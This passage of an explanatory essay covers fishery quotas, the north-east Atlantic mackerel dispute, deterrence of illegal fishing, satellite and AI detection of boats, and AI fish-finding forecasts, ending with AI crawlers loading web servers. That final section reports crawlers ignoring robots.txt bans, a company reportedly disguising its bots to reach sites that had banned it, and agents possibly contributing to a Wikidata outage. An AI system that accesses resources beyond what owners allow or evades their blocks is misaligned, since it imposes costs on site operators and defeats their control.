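All the rules protected the resource about equally well, and average earnings rose, but the players who depended most on the resource often lost. This is probably mainly because people were not fully selfish to begin with. With no rule, average use was 28.6 units instead of 32, and a player who put in all four units earned about 577 points. The fixed quota should have given that player 544 points, and the other two rules 574. So players who had been taking the maximum while others held back stood to lose under any rule. The better Texas shrimpers were in a similar position when the only workable limit was the same for everybody.

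Under the fee, 84% of the use came from the players who gained most from the resource, compared with 75% under tradable quotas. But groups overshot the target 27.6% of the time under the fee, which the quotas made impossible. Technology didn't improve in the game, and a fee would be harder to run if it did. On Gordon's lake, a tax that holds the stock at 50 tonnes would have to be half the price of the fish once catchability has doubled, and three quarters once it has doubled again. Scherrer and Galbraith expect the same problem with any rule that works by making fishing more expensive, since the cost has to rise as fast as the boats improve.

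### What the world's stocks look like

In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Hilborn and colleagues examined stock records from around the world for the effect of management. The stocks that scientists formally assess, which provide about half of the world's reported catch, were on average growing and roughly at their target levels. Regions with less developed management fished about three times as hard and had about half as many fish relative to those targets.

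This is a correlation, and rich countries at high latitudes are better able to pay for both surveys and patrols, as Scherrer and Galbraith note. Scientists also know least about the stocks that nobody assesses. But boats were improving in the well-managed regions too, probably at least as fast in the early decades, so the record is evidence against the idea that fishery rules must fail as technology improves.

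The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 2025 review of 2,570 stocks classed 64.5% as fished sustainably and 35.5% as overfished. The sustainable share was 92.7% in the north-east Pacific, which includes Alaska, but 35.1% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Because regions differ this much, the global average is of little use for judging the rules.

### Mackerel, or agreeing on everything except the shares

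A catch limit also works only if the users accept their shares of it. Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of the EU, the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises all six on how much to catch. In several recent years they agreed on ICES's figure as the total but not on how to divide it, and each declared its own quota. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010. For 2025, ICES advised a catch of 577,000 tonnes, and the declared quotas totalled 761,000 tonnes.

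The assessment uses egg counts, a research survey and tagged fish rather than commercial catch rates, so improving boats did not mislead the scientists here. The change was in who caught the fish. The percentages below compare shares of the total catch, calculated from ICES records, with the shares that four of the states agreed on in December 2025.

| | 2006 | 2011 | 2024 | Share in the 2025 deal |
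|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.9% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Faroe Islands | 2.5% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Norway | 25.0% | 21.9% | 27.9% | 26.4% |
| UK | 21.1% | 19.1% | 25.1% | 30.55% |
| EU countries (without the UK) | 37.3% | 19.8% | 17.6% | not a party |
| Russia | 6.9% | 7.8% | 9.4% | not a party |

Iceland's mackerel catch rose from 4,222 tonnes in 2006 to 159,263 tonnes in 2011 as the fish spread north and west into its waters. By 2025 the stock had fallen below about 3.1 million tonnes of spawning fish, which ICES regards as the critical limit, under which breeding is likely to suffer. ICES cut its recommended catch for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes.

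Four states then made a deal without the EU and Greenland. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets the total catch limit for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes and runs through 2028. The shares in the table are what each state has left after trading quota with the others. They add up to about 79%, which leaves about 21% for the EU, Greenland and Russia, which took 29% of the catch in 2024. The claims of all the coastal states still come to about 107.5% of the limit, down from almost 118%, according to World Fishing.

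By then the EU also disputed the total of 299,010 tonnes, objecting that it was 72% above the advice and that nobody had consulted it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it*. ICES had listed that figure among the alternatives to its main advice. It estimated a 57% chance that the stock would still be below the critical limit in 2027 with that catch, against 50% with the advised one. The actual catch in 2026 will be around 400,000 tonnes, roughly half of the previous year's, according to *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), an announcement by Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet.

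In September 2026 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the stock limit, and doubled its advised catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. The chair of a Scottish industry group said this vindicated the four states' decision (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). That claim is not well supported, because in 2025 ICES had forecast a 2026 stock of only 2.8 million tonnes even with no catch that year. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the size of the 2026 catch limit. The Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist credits the sharp cut in catches and a decent number of two-year-old fish joining the stock. He still sees a 33% risk that the stock will be below its limit in 2028 if everyone follows the new advice.

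The states' bargaining resembles the repeated game in which a strong user stays in an agreement only if his share beats what he could take alone. Iceland could fish in its own waters with or without a deal, and the others adjusted the shares in their 2024 agreement to bring it in, according to FiskerForum. Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field*, a press release from the EU fishing industry, complains that the outcome rewards countries for years of inflated quotas. Iceland would answer that the fish are in its waters, and the agreement does treat research on where mackerel live as a basis for dividing them. Both claims can be true. If a state expects its future share to follow its recent catches, it gains by overfishing during the talks, and this problem gets worse the longer the talks last.

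The EU has meanwhile followed the lower catch advice. Like the cooperative fishers in Dayanıklı and Laurière's model, it therefore leaves more fish for those who limit their catch less.

Russia has capable boats but no coast to bargain with in the mackerel fishery. It takes around 90% of its mackerel in international waters, and for 2026 it set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. In August the regional fisheries commission capped its catch in those waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members from refuelling boats that carry more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Russia had caught about as much as Iceland in 2024. The others seem to have treated the two differently because of control of the water and politics, more than because of the strength of either fleet.

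Other fisheries are stuck at the same point. Bylett (2026) reported in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that countries fishing for yellowfin tuna in the Atlantic again failed to agree on how to divide the catch in November 2026, after exceeding the total catch limit for 12 years in a row.

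## Can monitoring and enforcement keep up with the strongest users?

The states that fish for mackerel publish their quotas, so anyone can add them up and see that the total exceeds the scientific advice. Violations by individual skippers are harder to detect because they usually happen at sea, where nobody is looking. A boat that catches more fish per hour also gains more from each hour of illegal fishing, so a fine that deters ordinary skippers may be too small to deter the one with the best boat.

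### The arithmetic of deterrence

A skipper who cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F ≥ G,

where p is the chance that inspectors catch him and make him pay, F is the fine, and G is what he gains from one offence. If p is 1% and the fine is 10,000, cheating costs him 100 on average, which deters any boat that would gain up to 100. A boat whose better gear brings in 300 per offence still comes out 200 ahead on average each time it cheats.

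Regulators can restore deterrence by raising either the chance of detection or the fine. Tripling the chance of detection to 3% would be enough here, and so would a flat fine of 30,000, though that is three times what it takes to deter ordinary skippers. A flat fine also deters less as boats improve. At 3.2% a year, an offence that brings in 100 today would bring in 188 in 20 years.

A fine set as a multiple of the illegal catch's value avoids both problems because it rises in proportion to the catch. Ignoring fuel and crew costs, the multiple needed for deterrence depends only on p, the chance of detection. It is about 100 when p is 1% and about 5 when p is 20%. These costs lower both figures somewhat.

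But nobody can collect a fine of a hundred times the catch from an owner who doesn't have the money. When inspectors caught operators fishing illegally for Patagonian toothfish in the Southern Ocean in the late 1990s, the operators abandoned their ships and bought new ones, according to *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026). High fines also give skippers more reason to evade inspectors. *On avoidance activities in fishery enforcement models* shows in theory how this can undo part of a fine's effect by lowering p, the chance of being caught. The owner of the strongest boat has the most to gain from evasion and probably the most money to spend on it.

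### What inspectors find

Fines for illegal fishing have mostly been far too low. *Global Scope and Economics of Illegal Fishing* (Sumaila, Alder and Keith, 2006), as summarised by Le Billon and colleagues, estimated that even if authorities detected 20% of offences, fines would have had to be 24 times higher to make illegal fishing unprofitable. At a more realistic detection rate of 5% to 10%, they would have had to be 74 to 173 times higher. For groundfish such as cod and haddock off New England, the gain from illegal fishing was about five times the expected penalty, according to the Lenfest Ocean Program's *New England Fisheries Enforcement* (2009). The captain of a mid-sized trawler could add an average of $4,334 to his profit on each trip by fishing illegally.

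Detection rates are harder to pin down, since nobody has a list of the offences that inspectors missed. Oyanedel, Gelcich and colleagues (2025), in *Improving detectability of illegal fishing activities across supply chains*, estimated them from the records of land-based inspections in Chile. An inspection had an 18% chance of finding a violation where one existed, and about 7% of all inspections found one. The chance that an offence leads to a penalty, p, must be much lower than 18%, because most offenders never meet an inspector. Longer inspections found more, but larger teams found less, perhaps because people saw them coming.

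In the Netherlands, a single patrol ship covers the whole offshore zone, and its inspectors typically board one or two boats a day from Monday to Thursday. The Dutch fleet has about 500 boats, so each has at most a 1.6% chance of being boarded in a typical week. Crews track the ship and reportedly warn each other on the messaging app Telegram, and those who know where it is can bring their chance of being boarded close to zero.

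Kastoryano and Vollaard (2022), in *Nautical Patrol and Illegal Fishing Practices*, studied what the fleet does when the patrol ship is away. The ship is absent about 19 weeks a year because of holidays, repairs and missions abroad, all unrelated to the fish. Trawlers that catch sole must use a mesh of at least 80 millimetres. Crews who cheat fit a second net inside the first or weave lines through it, which roughly halves the mesh size and keeps more small fish in the net. In the weeks without patrols, small sole made up a larger share of landings than in the weeks just before or after.

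The size of the difference suggests that 13% to 18% of the boats switched to illegal nets when the ship was away. The University of Reading's summary of the published version gives 14%. This method would miss any boats that used illegal nets all the time. For every extra adult sole that the illegal nets caught, crews threw back about seven undersized sole and 18 undersized plaice, mostly dead, so the landings greatly understate the damage to the stock.

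Official compliance rates can therefore be badly misleading. The US Coast Guard regularly cited high compliance at sea as proof that its programme worked. Price argues in *Reassessing the value of US Coast Guard at sea* that the real rates are far lower because boardings miss many violations.

### Why most fishers don't cheat more

If the gain from breaking the rules in New England was five times the expected penalty, a fleet that cared only about money would have broken them almost constantly. But most of the catch was legal. King and Sutinen (2010), in *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, the study behind the Lenfest figures, estimated that 12% to 24% of the catch was illegal, up from 6% to 14% in the 1980s.

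The usual explanation for why most fishers comply, even when cheating would earn them more than the fine, is that they feel obliged to follow the rules and care what their neighbours think. Laboratory players who share a pool of resources also take less than selfish players would. In New England, a small group of chronic offenders took most of the illegal catch. The researchers warned that the other fishers' sense of duty was weakening, because they had come to doubt the rules and could see cheats getting away with it. The evidence for this explanation comes partly from a survey, and people may well overstate how much duty moves them, but it is hard to explain their compliance without some such motive.

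Enforcers therefore have to consider how their penalties look to people who mostly comply. King and Sutinen recommend severe penalties for repeat offenders and milder ones for occasional lapses, many of which are accidents. Uniformly harsh fines would satisfy the deterrence condition more easily, but could erode some of the goodwill that produces most compliance. Le Billon and colleagues report that in many case studies fisheries management worked best when it relied on collaboration rather than coercion. They also say fishers are more likely to break rules that ignore customary rights or punish small boats disproportionately.

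Fishers can also watch each other. In 2019, when young sole were unusually plentiful, the Dutch fishermen's association asked its members to spare the undersized ones and, if necessary, to "hold others to account". But without penalties, mutual monitoring can backfire, as it did in the experiment by Brent and colleagues. Local cooperation can also work against the rules, as the Dutch crews' messages about the patrol ship do.

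### How a satellite finds a fishing boat

Tracking fishing boats starts with transponders. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity and position by radio, mainly to prevent collisions. Satellites and coastal stations pick up the signals, and anyone can follow them, but a crew can switch the device off. A vessel monitoring system (VMS) sends similar reports to the fisheries authority instead of the public. EU boats longer than 15 metres must report their position every hour.

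Satellite radar can find boats that send no transponder signal. It sends microwave pulses toward the sea, and a metal hull reflects them more strongly than the water around it. The boat therefore shows up as a bright spot, even at night or under cloud. An AI model separates boats from other bright objects and estimates their length and how likely they are to be fishing. Analysts then compare the boats' positions with transponder signals from the same moment and classify any boat without a match as untracked.

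A radar study cited by Le Billon and colleagues found that, between 2017 and 2021, an average of at least 28,800 fishing vessels longer than 15 metres were at sea at any moment. Only about a quarter were publicly visible through their AIS transponders, which left more than 21,000 that the public could not track. Many of these may have been fishing legally, since some countries don't require AIS and some boats report only to their own government. The figure therefore measures how little outsiders can check rather than how much illegal fishing there is.

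Small boats are harder to find. According to *Ask Global Fishing Watch* (Vargas Poulsen, 2026), more than 2 million of them fish around the world and rarely broadcast their position. The monitoring organisation Global Fishing Watch looks for them in optical satellite images, but each pixel covers about 3 metres, so a boat 5 to 10 metres long is only a few pixels across. An AI model marks anything that might be a boat and estimates its length, speed and heading. The first pass includes false detections because sunlight glinting off the water, whitecaps and other boats' wakes look much like small boats.

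In a University of Oxford study, researchers fitted Balearic shearwaters and other seabirds off Spain with GPS and sound recorders to find boats missing from public tracking systems, according to SEJ's *These Airborne Undercover Agents Eavesdrop on Hidden Fishing Fleets* (2026).

In September 2026 Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced a partnership with Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory whose Skylight platform also detects suspicious vessels. The two plan to build detection models together and feed Skylight's real-time detections into Global Fishing Watch's tools for managers of protected areas. They also want to develop AI agents like Skylight's Shippy, which officials could ask about a vessel's history or unusual activity near a marine reserve. The agent would search the data and return vessels and events to investigate. According to Skylight's *Ai2 and Global Fishing Watch unite to bring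 AI agents*, people will still decide what the signals mean and how to act on them. The agents could save analysts much searching, but the announcement describes plans and gives no figures on offences stopped.

### What a position cannot prove

Satellites are good at showing where a boat is, which settles some kinds of offence and is of little use for others.

| Rule | What would prove a breach | Possible sources |
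|---|---|---|
| Closed area | The boat's identity and its position while fishing | Transponder, or a satellite image plus something that identifies the boat |
| Limit on fishing days | Time spent fishing | Transponder |
| Catch quota | Weight and species of the catch | Port inspection, sales records, cameras |
| Minimum mesh size | The net in use | Boarding, cameras |
| Ban on discarding | Fish going over the side | Cameras, an observer on board |

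The Dutch study found illegal nets without boarding any boats, but its method shows a pattern across the fleet and could not be used to convict a particular skipper. Proving what a boat caught requires an observer or cameras on board. Kastoryano and Vollaard cite estimates of €200,000 a year per ship for an observer and €8,000 to €13,000 for cameras. For a fleet of 500 boats, observers would cost €100 million a year and cameras €4 million to €6.5 million. The boats in their study landed about €60,000 of sole and plaice in an average week, so a year of cameras would cost each boat less than two days' catch.

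The cameras record the crew hauling in and sorting the fish, and software or a person on shore reviews the footage. In pilot projects up to 2020, software could tell endangered species from saleable fish, but it struggled to tell young fish from adults in large hauls, which is necessary for enforcing a mesh rule or a discard ban. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so this limit may not last. The EU's new control rules require cameras on vessels longer than 18 metres at high risk of illegal discarding, according to ICSF, an organisation that supports small-scale fishers.

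### Objections to being watched

Maine began requiring GPS trackers on all federally permitted lobster boats in 2023, and the lobsterman Frank Thompson sued, arguing that the tracker was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. His lawyer objected that the device follows private boats "even when they are off the job" (Whittle, 2026, *Supreme Court to decide whether to hear Maine lobsterman's challenge*). A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2025, and on 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The refusal leaves the trackers in place but does not settle the constitutional question nationally.

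The state would use the data to inform its lobster stock assessment as well as to catch offenders, its marine resources commissioner said (Whittle, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*). New England's lobster population has been declining, and the Norwegian lobster records showed that scientists can badly misjudge a stock when they know little about how people fish it.

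People still disagree about what the devices should collect and who may see it (Marketplace, *When fisheries monitoring raises surveillance concerns*, 2026). Fishers have a commercial reason to care as well as a constitutional one, because a record of where a good skipper fishes shows where the best grounds are. In the Australian prawn fleet, trawlers without GPS already followed the ones that had it. Public tracking could give a skilled small operator's knowledge to a company with better software for using it. Sending reports only to the authorities, as with VMS, reduces this risk, but then outsiders have to trust the authorities to act on them.

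### Seeing an offence and punishing it

The power to punish a boat depends on where it is and which flag it flies. A coastal state can prosecute illegal fishing within its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from shore. On the high seas beyond that, the state that registered the boat is mainly responsible for enforcement. Owners can choose a state that has not joined the relevant agreements or has little interest in policing its fleet, and they can change the boat's name and flag after an offence. The registered owner may also be a front company. Ghana bars foreigners from owning trawlers under its flag, yet Chinese companies are the real owners of many of them, and Ghana loses an estimated $14 million to $24 million a year in licence fees and penalties, according to Le Billon and colleagues.

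Countries can also act against illegal fishing in port, and the 84 parties to the Port State Measures Agreement must keep foreign vessels involved in it from using their ports. But a fishing boat can pass its catch to a refrigerated carrier at sea and arrive without it. Suspect boats tend to visit the stricter ports after meeting a carrier. Even in the western and central Pacific tuna fishery, one of the most closely monitored in the world, public data were not enough to verify the vast majority of these transfers.

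Enforcement also requires money for patrols. The EU set aside €580 million between 2014 and 2020 for monitoring and enforcement, which bought or upgraded patrol boats and funded AI models that help choose which vessels to inspect. About two thirds of the illegal trade, by value, starts in the waters off West Africa, East Asia and Southeast Asia, where many coastal states have far less to spend. Free satellite alerts don't help much if a coastguard can't afford the fuel to respond to them.

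Even when offenders are caught and punished, the penalty may be too small to deter them. European Union auditors reported in 2022 that 92% of the serious infringements that member states detected led to an investigation or prosecution, and that 92% of all cases pursued ended in a sanction. But the average fine for a similar offence ranged from around €200 in Cyprus, Lithuania and Estonia to more than €7,000 in Spain. If the chance of detection is 1%, a €7,000 fine deters a skipper who would gain up to €70 from the offence, while a €200 fine deters one who would gain up to €2.

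The European Union has since tied fines for serious infringements to the value of the illegal catch, but its revised rules on penalty points probably deal better with strong boats. Eighteen points suspend a boat's licence for at least two months, and 90 revoke it permanently. One inspection can add at most 12 points, and three years without a serious infringement clear them all. A skipper who cheats once a week for 45 weeks a year at a 1% risk of detection has about a one in four chance of going three years undetected, so the points fall mostly on chronic offenders. The best boat also loses the most catch during a suspension. The points stay with the licence if the owner sells it, which closes one of the easier ways to escape them.

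Trade pressure can influence states that don't control their own fleets. The EU warns such countries and can then ban imports of their fish, and its auditors found that this had prompted reforms in most of them. The threat is weaker against countries that sell the EU very little fish, as was the case for many of those warned.

### Has better detection reduced illegal fishing?

The Dutch study is good evidence that patrols reduce offences, since part of the fleet changes its nets when the patrol ship leaves. There is much less evidence that satellites and AI do. Le Billon and colleagues put the illicit seafood trade at 7.7 to 14 million tonnes a year from 2005 to 2014, and 8.4 to 15.4 million from 2015 to 2019. These ranges are too wide to reveal a small change, but they don't show a large fall while satellite monitoring was spreading.

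Unreported catches, a broader category, have declined since the mid-1990s. The decline began well before AI could scan satellite images of the ocean, and it may partly reflect import controls, or illegal catch that owners now pass off as legal. Counts of recorded offences are no help either, because they rise with inspectors' effort. Three EU countries and the UK found about 75% of the infringements that European states reported, and their fishers probably don't break the rules that much more often than everyone else's.

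### Does AI help enforcers as much as extractors?

Enforcers may be able to keep up because they have so much room to improve. If the chance of a penalty is 1%, a few good tools could triple it within a few years. A boat whose catch rate grows by 3.2% a year takes 35 years to triple that rate, and with it the gain from an offence. Owners can switch off a transponder, but they can't hide a steel hull from radar, and analysts can go back through old images when they learn what to look for.

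Better targeting also helps when the number of inspectors stays the same. Suppose 75 boats in a fleet of 500 are cheating, and the patrol ship can board eight a week. If it chooses at random, each cheating boat has a 1.6% chance of being boarded in a given week. If AI could identify exactly which boats were cheating, that chance would rise to almost 11%. Real predictions would be much less accurate, but even moderately good ones might raise p several times over.

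Extractors may have the advantage because they need to do less to benefit from new technology. An owner who buys a better fish finder uses it the same day and keeps the profit. An enforcer has to see the boat, identify it, prove what it did, have legal authority over it, and then collect a penalty. AI mostly improves the first two steps, and even the best images won't lead to a penalty if the flag state will not prosecute. Fishers can also use AI to avoid patrols. The Dutch ship keeps to a fixed weekly schedule and its last signalled position is public, so a program that forecasts its position the next day would not be hard to write.

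Extractors can also take more without breaking any rule, which even perfect monitoring would not prevent. Under a cap on fishing days, for example, better boats could empty the lake without any breach of the rule. AI can therefore help enforcers keep pace only where a rule limits the catch itself, as a quota does, and where the state is able and willing to punish violations.

Under those conditions, enforcers probably gain at least as much as extractors, particularly in closed areas, where a boat's position is most of the proof. On the high seas they probably don't. The tools also affect strong and weak users differently. Satellites detect large boats best, but the owners of those boats are the ones who can change flags, hide behind other companies and treat fines as a running cost. Small boats are hard to detect from space but easy to inspect on the beach. In Chile, Oyanedel and colleagues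 found that small-scale fishers received 41% of the inspection effort and restaurants 2%, although violations were easiest to detect in restaurants. An agency under pressure to show results could easily use better data to catch more of the same people.

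## Where does AI already give some users an advantage over a shared resource?

Inspectors use satellites and AI to find fishing boats, and some fishing companies now use similar tools to find fish. The companies' forecasts are the closest real counterpart to the better fish finder on the lake. AI companies have also gained an advantage on the public web, where their programs copy pages from servers that other people pay for.

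### Forecasts for tuna and pollock

The Icelandic company GreenFish trains its models on decades of catch logs, satellite data, and environmental forecasts from the European and American space agencies, according to the Global Seafood Alliance, an industry association. The logs record what boats caught and where, so the models can learn which sea conditions went with good catches. The models then predict where similar conditions will appear over the next eight days.

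The known buyers are mostly large. American Seafoods, a major producer of Alaska pollock, agreed to use the forecasts on its six factory vessels, according to FiskerForum. Newer customers include Baja Aqua Farms and Grupomar, two established Mexican operators, according to World Fishing. A forecast that only such companies can buy creates a capability gap, but the gap may close. UiT's *FISH-AI* describes a Norwegian university project to extend forecasts of fishing grounds from two or three days to one or two weeks and offer them to fishers on an easy-to-use platform.

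Tuna purse seiners also get data from their floating objects. Many of the floats carry a buoy with an echo sounder, which sends sound pulses downwards and measures what comes back. The echoes are hard to read, and companies often needed an expert biologist to interpret them. *Tun-AI* is a model trained on 20 years of catches from OPAGAC, a Spanish association of tuna boat owners, matched with the buoy readings and ocean data from the days before each catch. It learned which readings tend to come before a good haul, and the buoy maker Satlink now sells it. The Indian Ocean's tuna commission counted about 9,000 buoys that purse seine crews were monitoring there in late 2024 (IOTC, 2025), far too many for biologists to interpret by hand.

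### How much more do they catch?

GreenFish reports that its predictions are at least 75% accurate for any species in any area, according to Fish Focus. It is hard to judge how much this helps a skipper without knowing what counts as a correct prediction, or how often an experienced skipper would have been right anyway. Atuna's *How Predictive AI Gives Fishing Companies A Competitive Edge* reports that shorter searches save fuel, and the EU CAP Network lists fuel savings among the benefits of a rival system, TunaTech, but neither gives a measured figure. CORDIS's *Tuning up* describes an EU project that fitted two tuna vessels with monitoring equipment and anticipates fuel savings of 20% or more.

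No independent study seems to have measured how much AI forecasts increase a boat's catch or reduce its fuel use, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on fish stocks.

*Quantifying the increase in fishing efficiency* (Wain, Guéry and colleagues, 2020) provides independent evidence on echo-sounder buoys from the catches of French purse seiners in the Indian Ocean between 2010 and 2017. It compared hauls on a vessel's own floats, with and without echo sounders, and on floats whose signals the vessel could not read. Vessels caught about 2 to 2.5 tonnes more per haul, or roughly 10%, on their own floats with echo sounders. Captains were no less likely to come up empty, but they made fewer hauls of under 25 tonnes and more above that, presumably because they could skip floats with few fish. The full gain may well be larger, because the study measured the catch per haul and not the time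 saved by skipping poor floats.

Almost the entire French fleet switched to these buoys around the start of 2012, so any gap between its vessels closed quickly, as it had in the Australian prawn fleet. A smaller gap remains at each float, because only its owner and vessels sharing the owner's data can tell from a distance whether there are tuna underneath. On Gordon's lake, a boat needed an advantage of about 25% to shut the others out, so a 10% advantage would give a skipper a larger share of the catch but not all of it.

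The Pacific evidence is less clear. *Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026), a July report to the region's fisheries commission, found no clear upward trend in catch per haul since 2007 or catch per fishing day since 2008, although acoustic buoys had become standard by then. Catch per haul on floats and other floating objects had risen from 1990 to about 2007, while drifting floats with tracking buoys spread. Hamer and Teears suggest that the acoustic sensors may not be very accurate, and that fees for entering each state's waters stop vessels from following their floats.

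A steady catch per day can hide a shrinking stock, as it did for the lobster fishers. Hamer and Teears therefore divided the daily skipjack catch by the estimated size of the stock, and found no rise in this ratio in the waters of the states that sell fishing days. This conflicts with the estimated rises of 3% to 6% a year for Pacific purse seiners. If their finding is right, the cap on fishing days has worked better than those estimates imply. But the finding depends on the stock assessment, and the previous assessment, from 2022, implied a rise of about 2% a year. The office that represents the states selling the days co-submitted the report, and it has an interest in the scheme looking sound. The data end in 2024, so they provide little evidence about the newest forecasting tools.

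### Does finding fish sooner mean taking more of them?

Satlink's *Smart Buoys and Sustainable Tuna Fisheries* argues that better buoys do not increase fishing pressure, because international limits cap the total catch and efficient boats reach the cap with less wasted effort. This is true where the limits actually restrict the catch. According to the IOTC, some purse seiners in the Indian Ocean stop fishing before the end of the year because of catch limits. For them, a better forecast saves fuel without harming the stock.

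The argument fails where the limit is on fishing days, as in the western Pacific, or where countries ignore the limit, as they have for Atlantic yellowfin. It also fails under open access, because cheaper fishing lowers the stock level at which boats stop fishing. CORDIS puts fuel at about half of a tuna vessel's operating costs, so a 20% fuel saving would cut those costs by about 10%. If every boat on Gordon's lake made that saving, the stock would settle at 45 tonnes instead of 50. This modest drop is a simple model's prediction, and it counts only fuel savings, not any increase in the catch per day.

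The same forecasts could help protect a stock if managers had them. FiskerForum reports that GreenFish's predictions of capelin numbers around Iceland closely matched the marine institute's acoustic surveys, which found too few fish for a quota in the 2024–25 season. One season's agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are reliable, but a cheap estimate that doesn't depend on catch rates would be valuable for the many stocks that have no survey.

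It is unclear whether fishers without forecasts have responded by holding back less, because research on these tools measures catches and costs, not what other boats do.

### Crawlers on other people's servers

A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds. Search engines have depended on crawlers since the 1990s. AI companies use them to collect training data and to find current pages for chatbot answers, and AI agents now fetch pages while carrying out users' requests. Copying a Wikipedia article leaves it there for everyone else, so the text is not a commons in the sense used here. The server is closer to one, because every request takes up capacity that the site's owner pays for and another visitor could have used.

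The Wikimedia Foundation's bandwidth use has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. In April 2025 The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported a finding by the foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic.

Bots cost the foundation more per page than human readers do because they more often request pages that few people read. The foundation has two main data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of pages that people nearby have recently read. If a thousand people in one region read the article on a football final, a main data centre sends the page once and the caching centre can serve the other 999. A crawler that downloads a thousand obscure articles can require a main data centre to send a thousand pages. Crawlers also visit the foundation's bug tracker and code review pages, which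 few readers open.

In May 2026 Wikidata's query service, which lets researchers and developers search Wikipedia's underlying database of facts, had a partial outage. Half of outside queries timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites the Wikimedia Foundation's incident report. The foundation later found that agents operated by OpenAI had crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, and said they may have contributed to the outage, though the extent is unknown (Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation also complained about how much effort its staff spent working out whose agents they were.

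Smaller hosts are less able to absorb such traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported in 2024 that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost the site more than $5,000 in bandwidth. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its traffic from file downloads fell by three quarters. Drew DeVault, founder of the code host SourceHut, wrote in 2025 that he was spending between a fifth and all of his time in any given week fending off crawlers.

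Site owners put up with search crawlers because they got visitors in return. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI's crawler about 1,700, and Anthropic's about 73,000. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, and its count may miss visitors who arrive from a chatbot's app, but those problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) describes a 300% surge in automated traffic that brought site owners no new revenue.

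AI companies have a large advantage over human readers, who open pages one at a time. Crawling has also grown across the industry. Between July 2024 and July 2025, requests rose by 147% from OpenAI's training crawler and by 843% from one of Meta's crawlers.

### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

The web's main rule for crawlers is voluntary. Since 1994 site owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists which bots may visit which pages and how long they should wait between requests. The file is not legally binding, and it works only if a crawler is programmed to fetch and follow it.

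In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots complied with robots.txt at Duke University. They recorded 40 days of traffic on 36 websites, including visits from 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they also tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second asked most bots to visit only one section, and the third asked most bots to stay out. The table shows how far seven AI-related bots complied.

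| Bot | Operator promises to obey | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | No pages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

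A score of 100% in the last column means the bot read robots.txt and requested nothing else. Scores for the 30-second wait are less informative, because many bots already waited at least 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to.

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey stricter rules less often, which is true on average, but four of these seven obeyed the total ban completely. Two of the four, both from OpenAI, mostly ignored the milder rule about sections, so a site owner who wants less crawling rather than none may get better results by banning them outright. Applebot, which made about a sixth of recorded visits across the 36 sites, hardly complied with the ban despite Apple's promise. Some of those visits may have come from other bots using Apple's name, which the file cannot detect.

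Bots that hide their identity are probably a bigger problem, and the experiment could not score them. Bots that named themselves made only 42% of the visits, and the rest came from people and an unknown number of disguised crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access, reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared identities and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its crawler. A ban therefore most restricts the crawlers that identify themselves and obey it, while others can keep collecting, much like the fleets that gain when their rivals follow the scientific advice.

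### Blocking, puzzles and payment

Site owners have responded by restricting crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in widely used AI training collections that robots.txt files restricted rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for text from the collections' most actively maintained sites. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites earlier work, which found that restrictions surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites invited AI crawlers in. OpenAI's GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often ban by name and also the one they most often allow by name, so owners disagree about whether appearing in a chatbot's answers is worth being crawled.

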